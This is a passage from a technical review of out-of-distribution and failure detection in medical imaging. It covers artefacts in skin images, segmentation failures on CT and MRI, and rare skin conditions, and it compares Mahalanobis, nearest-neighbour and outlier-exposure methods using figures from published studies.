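The 2023 study left open how foreign objects affect the diagnosis. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, investigated this with 250 skin images with rulers and 228 breast ultrasound images with text annotations. They trained ResNet18 and VGG16 on images from the same collections without these artefacts. They then made a second version of each OOD image by covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the image, and compared the models' predictions on the two versions.

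The artefacts sometimes changed the diagnosis while leaving the model as confident as it was on familiar images. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. One possible reason is that an artefact can resemble a pattern that was associated with a diagnosis in the training data. Softmax confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether an artefact was present:

| OOD score | Rulers: ResNet18 / VGG16 | Text: ResNet18 / VGG16 |
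|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.493 / 0.519 | 0.558 / 0.524 |
| Mahalanobis, early layer | 0.769 / 0.725 | 0.771 / 0.725 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, same layer | 0.702 / 0.605 | 0.627 / 0.527 |
| Mahalanobis, first stage combined | 0.807 / 0.738 | 0.774 / 0.768 |

*AUROC for detecting the artefact, from Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024).*

The relative distance did worse than the plain one in all four tests. Lalam and colleagues used only the relative version on their Holter recordings, so these results strengthen the suspicion that the subtraction hid useful information there.

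But softmax confidence was generally better at failure detection, so Anthony and Kamnitsas tried each score as a filter for VGG16's predictions. The softmax filter made the remaining predictions more accurate but removed few of the artefact images. Among the artefact images it kept, a larger share of the diagnoses were correct only because of the artefact. The Mahalanobis filter removed more artefact images but could leave the remaining predictions less accurate than before.

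Applying the Mahalanobis filter and then the softmax filter removed artefact images and improved accuracy, but also rejected more images. If each filter kept 75% of familiar images and the two acted independently, only 56% would pass both. Rejecting more images can raise accuracy on its own, so a fairer test would compare the combination with a single, stricter filter that keeps the same share of images. The combination still makes sense because the two scores catch different problems.

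### Newer results on the same kinds of artefact

Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, studied pacemakers again, this time with a classifier for enlarged hearts. Their method trains a small network to separate each new image from the classifier's training images, and counts how many rounds of training this takes. An image that takes few rounds to separate is probably unfamiliar. The training images can stay with the developer, because the hospital and the developer exchange only network weights.

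This method reached an AUROC of 0.839 on pacemakers, compared with 0.555 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.777 for CIDER, which uses contrastive training followed by a Mahalanobis score. However, the method takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image.

On the breast ultrasound images with text, however, Wagner and colleagues' method reached only 0.666. Their Mahalanobis result was 0.608, while Anthony and Kamnitsas had obtained 0.771 with the Mahalanobis distance at an early layer. The training set-ups differed, but the choice of layer may explain much of the gap between the two Mahalanobis results. A new detector can therefore look better than it is when compared with a method that uses an unsuitable layer.

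An object's appearance affects how easily it is detected, as do its size and shape. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) added small squares to chest X-rays and tested classifiers that identify enlarged hearts, which appear as bright regions. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% in AUROC. When the team darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

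In skin images, the Mahalanobis distance similarly detected red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, much better than black ink. A likely reason is that colour changes lie along directions in which the training embeddings already vary widely, and the Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. The missed artefacts also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by about 20 percentage points for purple ink and about 9 for black ink.

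Red ink was easier to detect than black or purple ink at most layers of ResNet18, but no easier at some, so the choice of layer could hide this effect.

### Whether the finding held

A 2026 study by Krumpl and colleagues supports the claim that no single layer suits every kind of medical OOD data. They fitted layer weights using one set of OOD images and tested them on others. Early layers received more weight for some shifts in tissue images, intermediate layers for some shifts in surgical video, and deep layers for everyday photographs. A Mahalanobis ensemble with such weights reached an average AUROC of 0.984 on the medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, but only 0.544 on everyday photographs.

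Krumpl and colleagues' method, PRISM, avoids choosing layers. It scales the embedding from each selected layer to a length of 1, so that none dominates, and joins them into one long embedding. It then finds the 512 directions in which the training data vary most, and multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the embedding outside them. On the medical benchmarks, PRISM reached 0.949, compared with 0.835 for the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer. It needs no OOD examples for tuning, so it is more practical than four detectors with separately tuned thresholds.

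Using the last layer for OOD detection can also fail in large pretrained networks. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) studies two networks trained to match medical images with text. Its OOD score measures how clearly an image matches one of several descriptions, such as "a healthy brain MRI". In one of them, UniMedCLIP, early layers worked best for microscope images of tumour tissue and middle layers for brain scans.

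Without using OOD examples, Rai and colleagues chose the combination of layers that gave familiar images the most tightly clustered scores. This combination always included the final layer.

| Network and familiar images | Final layer: near-OOD / far-OOD | Selected layers: near-OOD / far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, brain MRI | 0.552 / 0.086 | 1.000 / 0.992 |
| UniMedCLIP, tumour tissue | 0.505 / 0.843 | 0.546 / 0.974 |
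| BioMedCLIP, brain MRI | 0.904 / 0.490 | 0.973 / 1.000 |
| BioMedCLIP, tumour tissue | 0.527 / 0.463 | 0.364 / 0.995 |

*AUROC from Rai and colleagues.*

The gains on brain scans were large, but the near-OOD task there was to tell CT from MRI, which look quite different. On the subtler tissue shifts, the selected layers barely helped UniMedCLIP and made BioMedCLIP worse than chance. A layer can give familiar images tightly clustered scores and still give unfamiliar images similar scores.

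Other pretrained networks do well at the last layer. Di Salvo and colleagues took last-layer embeddings from a general image network that had not been retrained for a diagnosis. These embeddings separated adult from child chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.931 using a Mahalanobis score and 0.940 using their own method. The same two scores reached only 0.572 and 0.592 on unseen types of skin lesion. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues found in *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) that most pretrained networks worked best at or near the final layer on everyday photographs. The last-layer weakness that Anthony and Kamnitsas found is therefore common in medical imaging but not universal.

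A detector that uses one embedding for the whole image may miss a very small object, even if the embedding comes from the right layer. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, made tiny changes to chest X-rays, such as blurring a few pixels, and trained simple classifiers to recognise them from the embeddings of five pretrained networks. With the standard whole-image embedding, the AUROC was near chance, between 0.500 and 0.524. These classifiers had labelled examples of the changes, so an OOD detector without such examples would be unlikely to do better.

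The information was still present in the final layer, which also holds a separate embedding for each small patch of the image. Using only the patches that contained the change raised the AUROC to almost 1, but the location of an unexpected object isn't known in advance. A detector could score every patch and keep the highest score, although hundreds of patches would create many more chances for a false alarm than four detectors do.

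## CT and MRI scans on which organ outlining fails

Many medical imaging models outline organs or lesions instead of making diagnoses. This task is called segmentation. The model labels every pixel of an image, or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a CT or MRI scan, as inside or outside the organ or lesion. Doctors use the outlines to measure how much of a lung is infected, for example, or to aim radiotherapy at a tumour and spare the organs around it.

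The Dice score measures how well a model's outline overlaps with an expert's. If A is the set of voxels that the model marks and B is the set that the expert marks, the score is:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 1 when the model's and expert's outlines are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. If the model marks 800 voxels, the expert marks 1,000, and 720 voxels are in both sets, the score is (2 × 720)/(800 + 1,000) = 0.80. Calculating the score for a new patient requires an expert to outline the organ, which is the work the model is meant to save.

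Failed outlines can easily go unnoticed. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out that segmentation is often one step in an automated analysis of a dataset too large to check by hand. If the next step calculates an organ's volume from a bad outline, nothing marks the result as wrong.

In a clinic, someone usually reviews the outline. But Woodland, Patel and colleagues warn in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that clinicians who mostly see good outlines may come to rely on the model too much. They cite an earlier liver model whose outlines were clinically acceptable in 96% of test cases. The two scans it outlined poorly showed a stent and fluid in the abdomen, which were absent from its training data.

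### Scoring a lung scan patch by patch

*Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (González, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2022) studies a task in which bad outlines are especially hard to spot. COVID-19 lesions are scattered through the lungs, so a wrongly outlined patch looks plausible, and even trained radiologists may not notice it at once.

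The team used nnU-Net, a popular framework that configures a segmentation network to suit each dataset. The network's encoder condenses the scan into feature maps, and its decoder turns these into an outline. The team trained the network on 160 chest CT scans from many hospitals and kept 39 from the same collection as in-distribution test data. The main OOD data were 70 scans from two other public collections, Mosmed and Radiopedia. The outlines were worse on these scans on average.

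The network processes a scan in overlapping patches. For each patch, González and colleagues took the feature maps at the end of the encoder and repeatedly averaged blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remained. This kept the computation manageable, since estimating a covariance matrix in their timing tests took 69 to 82 seconds for 10,000 numbers and almost two hours for 20,000.

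They then measured each patch's Mahalanobis distance from the training patches and averaged the distances over the scan, giving more weight to the centre of each patch. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the training scans. The baselines included Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs and test-time augmentation, which flips the scan in different ways and measures how much the outputs vary.

| OOD score | AUROC | OOD scans accepted |
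|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.75 | 79% |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.74 | 77% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.61 | 84% |
| Energy score | 0.31 | 90% |

*Results for the Mosmed and Radiopedia scans, from González and colleagues.*

The Mahalanobis detector was clearly the best of these. Its reported detection error implies that it also flagged about five of the 39 familiar test scans (13%), although the threshold was meant to flag only 5%.

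González and colleagues call a result a silent failure if the Dice score is below 0.6 and the detector raises no alarm. Their detector left no silent failures among the 70 OOD scans. An earlier version of the study, *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2021), reported an average Dice score of 0.744 for the scans that the detector accepted, compared with 0.614 for Monte Carlo dropout.

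However, the detector also flagged many OOD scans with good outlines, and it missed familiar scans on which the model had failed because the lesions were small or unusual. In a further test on 100 scans from the team's own hospital, it flagged 86% of those with COVID-19 and 82% of those with other lung conditions, although the outlines were much worse in the second group. It was less able to detect simulated image artefacts, with an AUROC of 0.83, and accepted 45% of the altered scans.

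The AUROC depended on the layer used, as it did with the pacemakers in Anthony and Kamnitsas's chest X-rays. It was 0.96 at the end of the encoder but 0.50 at the end of the decoder.

A low Dice score on a new dataset can result from differences in how experts outlined the scans. The experts who outlined the training scans drew broad regions around the lesions, while those who outlined the Radiopedia scans followed the edges more closely. A model that has learned the first style gets a lower score on the Radiopedia scans even if it finds every lesion.

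### More numbers than scans

Woodland and colleagues tested similar detectors on four models that outline the liver, two built with nnU-Net and two with Swin UNETR. They counted a test scan as OOD if the model's Dice score on it was below 0.95, regardless of where the scan came from. For one model that almost never reached 0.95, they lowered the threshold to 0.80.

They first tried the Mahalanobis distance without reducing the embedding. For the first Swin UNETR model, inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours, and the inverse took up 75.5 gigabytes. That size implies an embedding of nearly 100,000 numbers, but there were only 337 training scans.

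The covariance estimated from 337 scans in 100,000 dimensions is unusable for the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance in each direction. The scans can vary along at most 336 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in almost all of the 100,000. Similarly, two points in a plane have zero variance at right angles to the line through them, so any third point off that line is infinitely far away by this measure, however close it is to the line. In practice, rounding errors replace the zeros, and dividing by them produces enormous distances.

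The average distance was about 1,200 for the training scans, 1.47 billion for test scans with good outlines and 1.52 billion for test scans with poor ones. All the test scans were extremely unfamiliar by this measure, and the AUROC was 0.48.

Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids the problem by keeping only the directions in which the training data vary most, each at right angles to the others. Woodland and colleagues kept between 2 and 256 of these directions and used each scan's position along them to calculate its Mahalanobis distance. With 256 directions, the AUROC for the first model rose to 0.93, and scoring all 27 test scans took 2.8 seconds.

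A detector that uses PCA can miss an unfamiliar scan that differs mainly in the directions PCA discards. Woodland and colleagues caution that keeping only a few directions may be enough for a large organ such as the liver but may lose information about small structures such as tumours. Krumpl and colleagues' PRISM reduces this risk by also scoring the discarded part.

### Distance to the nearest training scans

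The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the training data form a single bell-shaped cluster. Suppose the training scans come from two hospitals and have embeddings of −11, −10, −9, 9, 10 and 11. A new scan at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, although the closest training scan is 9 units away. A new scan at 10 has a larger distance, about 1, even though a training scan has the same embedding.

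Nearest-neighbour scoring makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. The OOD score is the ordinary distance from the new embedding f(x) to the k-th closest training embedding f(z(k)):

s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(z(k))‖

The liver data gave some reason to prefer this method. When Woodland and colleagues plotted the training embeddings in two dimensions, the scans formed clusters by source, with gaps between them.

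| Model and test scans | Poor outlines | Mahalanobis, full embedding | Mahalanobis, pooled | Mahalanobis, PCA | Nearest neighbour, pooled | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, 27 MRI | 14 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Swin UNETR, 352 MRI | 7 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| nnU-Net, 352 MRI | 349 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| nnU-Net, 248 CT | 22 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

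*AUROC for detecting poor outlines, from Woodland and colleagues. Pooling averages neighbouring values, as in the COVID-19 study.*

Nearest-neighbour scoring also worked on the full embedding. For the nnU-Net MRI model, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 in 7 seconds, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.69 in 69 minutes. Nearest-neighbour scoring requires storing an embedding for every training scan, which Woodland and colleagues note could raise privacy concerns.

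The method's success is more likely due to its not needing a covariance matrix than to the separate clusters. In the best result for each MRI model, k was 256, the largest value tested, and the training sets had only 337 or 371 scans. The 256th-closest training scan is farther from the test scan than most of the training set is, so the score mainly reflects distance from the bulk of the data.

The high figures call for some caution because Woodland and colleagues chose the number of PCA directions, the pooling settings and k using results on the test scans. The AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 for the nnU-Net MRI model also depend on only three scans with good outlines. The second row has more good outlines but only seven poor ones. With PCA, a threshold that caught at least 90% of the poor ones, meaning all seven, would also flag 34% of the other 345 scans, or about 117 false alarms.

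No distance-based method worked well on CT. The best combined the Mahalanobis distance with UMAP, a dimensionality reduction method that tries to keep similar scans close together, and reached only 0.68. Simple softmax confidence did better on CT and on the 27 MRI scans. Monte Carlo dropout separated good and poor outlines perfectly on those 27 scans, but it used a separately trained model. The distance-based methods did much better than softmax confidence on the 352 MRI scans, which came from a different hospital system.

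### A good outline from a new hospital

The COVID-19 and liver studies lead to opposite conclusions about some scans. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one hospital and applied it to scans from five others. The average Dice score was 0.89 at one new hospital and 0.18 at another. Both of these hospitals placed the receiving coil inside the rectum, whereas the training hospital placed it on the body's surface.

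If OOD means coming from a new source, a detector should flag a scan from the first of these hospitals with a Dice score of 0.89, but if OOD means a Dice score below 0.80, it should accept the scan. Each hospital contributed 12 scans. A detector that flagged all 24 would be perfect by the first definition, but by the second it would send 12 good outlines for unnecessary review, assuming that every scan had its hospital's average score.

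Under the second definition, the detector must also flag familiar scans with bad outlines, so the task is close to failure detection. This definition fits the clinical purpose better, but which scans count as OOD depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.95, the scan that scored 0.89 would be OOD again. Woodland and colleagues' two models for the 352 MRI scans both had an average Dice score of 0.90, yet seven scans were OOD for one model and 349 for the other, almost entirely because the cut-offs differed.

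Zenk and colleagues showed that the ranking of methods depends on how "out-of-distribution" is defined. When they tested González and colleagues' detector on several kinds of scan, it ranked first on most datasets at recognising scans from a new source, but was not among the best at finding bad outlines.

The best method for detecting these failures was to train five networks, calculate the Dice score between each pair of their outlines, and average the ten scores. A low average means that the outlines differ. The method misses errors that all the networks share, such as when they all outlined an extra kidney that did not exist.

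### Looking at the outline instead of the scan

Joham and colleagues measured how unusual the outline is, using features such as its roundness and maximum diameter. They calculated the Mahalanobis distance between these features and those of expert outlines, so the method doesn't need access to the segmentation model. They also tried embeddings from DINOv3, a large general-purpose image network, taken either from whole images or mainly from the outlined region.

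The methods were compared by removing the most suspicious scans step by step and measuring the average Dice score of the rest. When prostate scans were ranked within each hospital, whole-image embeddings gave an average 0.073 lower than a perfect ranking. Focusing on the outlined region reduced the gap to 0.030, and the shape features to 0.028. The whole-image embeddings mostly captured how a hospital's scans look, which is little help in finding the ones with bad outlines.

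Ranking all hospitals together can hide this weakness, because a detector's score improves when it places an easy hospital above a difficult one. The shape method would probably work less well on lesions with no standard shape, such as those of COVID-19.

In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, Le, Tran and Le (2026) looked for unstable outlines of brain tumours without training several networks. They replaced the average and spread of a scan's feature maps with values from training scans, then measured how much the outline changed. They combined the size of this change with the model's uncertainty to rank scans for expert review.

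Le and colleagues defined failures as the worst fifth of outlines, so a perfect ranking would place all of them in the top 20% of scans. Reviewing the top 20% ranked by their combined score found 67.4% of the failures, compared with 65.2% for disagreement among three networks and 56.2% for uncertainty alone. They chose the combination on the same benchmark, so its small lead over the three networks needs confirmation.

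Other recent work still defines OOD by the content of the scan. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) tested a lung tumour model on patients without lung cancer, for whom any tumour outline would be wrong. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.992 on abdominal scans, 0.873 on chest scans with blood clots in the lungs, and 0.712 on scans of COVID-19 patients.

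Reducing the embedding with PCA helped in the liver study but not here, probably because there was little left for it to fix. This embedding had only 1,488 numbers, and Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan had already stabilised the covariance matrix with shrinkage, which blends it with a simpler matrix so that no direction has a variance near zero.

Their own method trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the features around each predicted tumour. It needs labelled examples of both kinds of scan, but 20 of each can be enough. It reached 0.958 on the blood-clot scans and 0.947 on the COVID-19 scans, a group it had not seen in training. Small errors were still hard to detect, and when the method was not tuned to a particular disease, it missed 69% of the blood-clot scans with the smallest predicted tumours.

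### Sending scans for manual outlining

Woodland and colleagues propose two uses for these scores. A clinic could attach a warning to suspicious outlines, and researchers with thousands of scans could review only those with high scores. The team tested the detectors on stored scans and did not measure whether a warning leads a clinician to correct more outlines.

In a study closer to clinical conditions, *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, members of the same group (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on a liver segmentation model already in use. The scans came from 400 of their own patients and 100 patients from nearly 70 sites in seven countries. One detector compares the surfaces of several predicted outlines instead of their volumes.

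Radiotherapy staff still check outlines slice by slice before planning treatment, according to *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, a 2026 review. A detector's flags would add to this check. They could direct staff to the worst outlines, but they could also make staff less careful with unflagged scans, which would be dangerous if the detector misses failures on familiar-looking scans.

A hospital in Eindhoven already monitors its automatic outlines in routine use, without an OOD detector. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that logs each automatic outline alongside the one used clinically and looks for unusual differences. It found 93 outliers in six months. The system needs the clinical outline for comparison, so it can reveal that a model is getting worse, but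 staff can't use it to decide in advance which scans to outline by hand.

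## Skin conditions missing from a dermatology model's training data

The random forest for lung tumour outlines needed labelled examples of unfamiliar scans. Dermatology has many comparable examples, because a large collection of skin photographs includes hundreds of conditions that are each too rare for a classifier to learn. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Google researchers used some of these conditions to train a model to detect the others.

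Rare skin conditions matter because together they account for many cases. Guha Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, an account of the study by two of its authors, cite earlier dermatology work in which hundreds of rare conditions made up about 20% of cases. A softmax classifier trained only on the common conditions would misdiagnose all of these patients.

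The team treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as known and the 199 rarer ones, some with only a single case, as outliers.

| | Known conditions | Cases | Rare conditions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

The same 26 known conditions appear in all three sets, but each rare condition appears in only one. The test therefore measures how well the detector flags conditions absent from its training and validation data. The team could tune the detector on the validation conditions without using the test conditions, a precaution missing from the ECG studies by Elul and colleagues and Yu and colleagues.

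### A class for every training outlier

A simple way to use the rare training cases is to put them all in one extra class, called a reject bucket. The network then has 27 outputs, and the probability of the last one is the OOD score. But this class has to cover 68 conditions that may have little in common apart from being rare.

Hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) gives each rare training condition a class of its own. The network has 26 + 68 = 94 outputs, with one softmax over all of them. For a training case with condition y, the loss has two parts:

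loss = −log p(y) − λ log P(group of y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the exact condition. The group is either "known" or "outlier", and its probability P is the sum of the probabilities of all the conditions in it. The constant λ is the weight of the second part.

The second part makes some mistakes more costly than others. Suppose a network knows acne and eczema and has three outlier classes, A, B and C. It receives a training case of A, and two versions of the network give these probabilities:

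| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acne | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Eczema | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Outlier A (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outlier B | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Outlier C | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Sum of the outliers | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Loss for the exact condition | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Loss for the group | 0.51 | 1.20 |

Both versions give the correct condition a 25% probability, so the first part of the loss is the same. The second part is much larger for version 2, which mostly mistakes the rare condition for acne. Version 1 gives the two other rare conditions a combined 35%, compared with 5% in version 2. Confusing one rare condition with another does little harm if the model will refuse the case either way.

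In use, the OOD score is the sum of the outlier probabilities. If version 1 gave the same output for a patient with a condition absent from training, acne would be the most likely single label, at 30%. But the OOD score would be 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the case. The detector can therefore flag a new condition without identifying it, as long as the case resembles the rare conditions, taken together, more than the known ones.

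The network learns to separate known conditions from outliers and to identify the exact condition at the same time. Guha Roy and Ren report that this worked better than doing the two in sequence, probably because the first step can become a bottleneck for the second.

### Pretraining on several photographs of one patient

The 68 rare training conditions average only 16 cases each, so the features a network learned in pretraining matter a great deal. The team compared four kinds of pretraining, two of which used labelled everyday photographs. One of these used ImageNet, a standard collection, and the other, BiT-L, used a far larger one.

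The other two, SimCLR and MICLe, use contrastive learning, which doesn't require diagnoses. SimCLR makes a matched pair from two randomly altered copies of one photograph, for example by cropping them and changing their colours. MICLe pairs different photographs of the same patient's condition, much as PCLR pairs two ECGs from one patient. These photographs differ in angle, distance and lighting in ways that artificial changes may not reproduce, so the network has to learn the features of the condition that they share.

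| Pretraining | Reject bucket | HOD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| BiT-L | 0.756 | 0.794 |
| SimCLR | 0.752 | 0.772 |
| MICLe | 0.767 | 0.788 |

*AUROC for detecting unseen rare conditions, from Guha Roy and Ren.*

HOD beat the reject bucket with every kind of pretraining, by 0.020 to 0.038. The benefit of contrastive pretraining is less clear. SimCLR was barely better than ImageNet, and MICLe added about 0.016 to SimCLR, so the pairs of real photographs seem to have helped. But the best result with HOD came from BiT-L, which is not contrastive. The amount of pretraining data also differed, so we can't tell from the table which method would perform best with equal data.

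Even the best AUROC, 0.794, is modest. If the scores of known and rare cases followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of known cases would catch about 31% of rare ones at that AUROC, and about 25% at the reject bucket's 0.756.

Combining several networks improved the results further. The team built a "diverse ensemble" from networks with different pretraining and different losses. It was better at both detecting rare conditions and diagnosing known ones than an ordinary ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks that share a design and a form of pretraining. Networks with similar designs and training are more likely to make the same mistake, as the kidney networks in Zenk and colleagues' study did.

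### What a refusal costs the user

AUROC treats all errors alike, so the team also gave each outcome a penalty meant to approximate its effect on users' trust.

| | Model names a known condition | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a known condition | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Patient has a rare condition | 1 | 0 |

The team penalized an unnecessary refusal half as much as a wrong diagnosis because the user is at least told to seek further advice. HOD had a lower total penalty than the reject bucket at every threshold they tried.

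In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, 200 have a rare condition and 800 have known ones, and the classifier is right about 75% of the known cases. If it answers every case, the total penalty is 400, with 200 for wrong diagnoses of known conditions and 200 for rare conditions. Adding a detector that flags half of the rare cases and 10% of the known ones lowers the total to 320, with 180 for wrong diagnoses of known conditions, 40 for unnecessary refusals and 100 for missed rare conditions.

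The result depends on the share of rare conditions in the test set, which is 44%, about twice their share in the clinic. With the same 75% accuracy, answering every test case would incur a penalty of 1,235, while refusing every case would incur only 596. A detector can therefore look very beneficial on this test set simply by refusing many cases. The comparison between HOD and the reject bucket is more reliable, since both were tested on the same mix of cases.

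The penalties also ignore how dangerous each condition is. Mistaking one mild rash for another carries the same penalty as labeling a rare skin cancer as a harmless condition. Guha Roy and Ren call these penalty values simplifications. Nobody asked users whether the model's refusals changed their trust in it.

### Whether some outliers prepare a model for others

Training on known outliers started outside medicine. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) added a loss computed on an auxiliary set of outliers to a model's ordinary training. The model then also detected unfamiliar data from sources absent from that set. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues found that a small collection of outliers could be enough. On one benchmark of everyday images, a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 0.793.

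In such benchmarks, a random photograph looks very different from the familiar class, so almost any outlier helps train the network. Rare skin conditions look much more like common ones. Outliers can still help here, as HOD detected 65 conditions absent from training better than a reject bucket did. But a rare blistering disease in the test set may closely resemble one with a different name in the training set. A detector could detect it for that reason and still miss a condition unlike anything in its training data.

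Training on outliers unrelated to the task seems to help much less. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on skin images with coloured reference charts, which were absent from the training data. Two of the methods, including Outlier Exposure, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, as outliers. These two were among five methods that change how the classifier is trained, and none of the five exceeded an AUROC of 0.73 on the charts. The best method that did not change the classifier's training reached 0.97 on charts with lesion-like colours and 0.96 on the others.

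Developers without suitable outliers can try to create them. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) generates artificial outliers to train a network that matches images with text. Using these outliers alone lowered the AUROC on Skin40, a collection of skin photographs, from 0.703 to 0.658. The AUROC rose to 0.733 only when the method also selected the more difficult outliers and combined features from several image scales. On ISIC-4, a set of skin lesion images, the complete method raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.857.

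These figures come from different tasks and are not directly comparable with Google's 0.794, but they suggest that unseen skin conditions remained difficult to detect in 2025. Di Salvo and colleagues' detector, published in 2026, did even worse on unseen types of lesion.

### A new camera or a new disease

A detector that reacts strongly to images from new equipment can be useless for detecting a new disease. Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) tested both cases in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*. Their classifier was trained on ISIC 2019, a collection of images taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin. To test for new diseases, they withheld two kinds of benign lesion from training, dermatofibromas (small fibrous lumps) and vascular lesions. To test for new equipment, they used SD-198, which consists mostly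 of ordinary camera and phone photographs but also covers many other diseases.

Their method, subset scanning, takes each unit in a layer and calculates the share of familiar images that produce at least as strong a response as the new image does. It then searches for the group of units whose responses are most unusual together. In some experiments, the team slightly altered the images before scanning.

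| OOD score | Dermatofibromas | Vascular lesions | SD-198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.809 | 0.732 | 0.744 |
| Subset scanning, softmax layer | 0.808 | 0.708 | 0.682 |
| Subset scanning, all layers, altered images | 0.476 | 0.404 | 0.910 |

*AUROC from Kim and colleagues.*

The method that best recognised the other collection was worse than guessing on the two unseen diseases. The layers near the input respond to colour, sharpness and lighting, which hardly differ between diseases in the same collection. A hospital that tested this detector only on another hospital's photographs would greatly overestimate how well it protects patients with rare diseases.

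Training can also make a change of equipment harder to detect. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) examined 13 classifiers trained to keep their embeddings from revealing whether an image came from ISIC or from PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs. Elul and colleagues had avoided such training to keep their relevance indicator working.

Tran's results partly support them. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two collections with an average AUROC of only 0.40, which means that smartphone photographs tended to score as closer to the training data than new ISIC images did. Four other distance-based scores performed about equally badly. However, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples from both collections could distinguish them using the same embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81. The embeddings therefore contained information that separated the collections,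 but in directions that distance from the training data did not capture.

One clue is that 62% to 64% of the smartphone images lay closest to the centre of the largest class, ordinary moles, compared with 53% of the ISIC images. The training specifically targeted these two collections, so detectors might do better on a third.

### Detection on light and dark skin

Most public collections of skin images contain few images of dark skin. A detector trained on them could treat dark skin itself as unfamiliar, or it could miss diseases that look different on it. Kim and colleagues checked for differences by estimating skin tone from the healthy skin in each image. They computed an angle from the average lightness L and the average yellowness b:

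angle = arctan[(L − 50) / b] × 180° / π

Angles above 41° counted as light skin, those from 28° to 41° as intermediate, and lower ones as dark.

| OOD score and unfamiliar images | Light | Intermediate | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, dermatofibromas | 0.810 (171) | 0.807 (52) | 0.749 (10) |
| Softmax, vascular lesions | 0.721 (185) | 0.758 (58) | 0.770 (9) |
| ODIN, dermatofibromas | 0.716 (171) | 0.699 (52) | 0.863 (10) |
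| ODIN, vascular lesions | 0.640 (185) | 0.649 (58) | 0.894 (9) |
| Softmax, SD-198 | 0.758 (986) | 0.737 (1,278) | 0.732 (326) |

*AUROC from Kim and colleagues, with the number of unfamiliar images in brackets.*

Detection was best on dark skin in 13 of the study's 18 comparisons. The figures for the two unseen diseases are very uncertain, because an AUROC based on ten images could easily be off by almost 0.2 in either direction. The differences were small on SD-198, which has far more images of dark skin.

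A higher detection rate on dark skin would not necessarily mean that the detector works better there. Kim and colleagues suggest that the network may flag these images partly because it saw few like them in training. In that case, it would also flag ordinary moles on dark skin. They divided only the images of unfamiliar conditions by skin tone, so we cannot tell from the study whether this happened. A fair test would also measure how often the detector flags familiar conditions on each skin tone.

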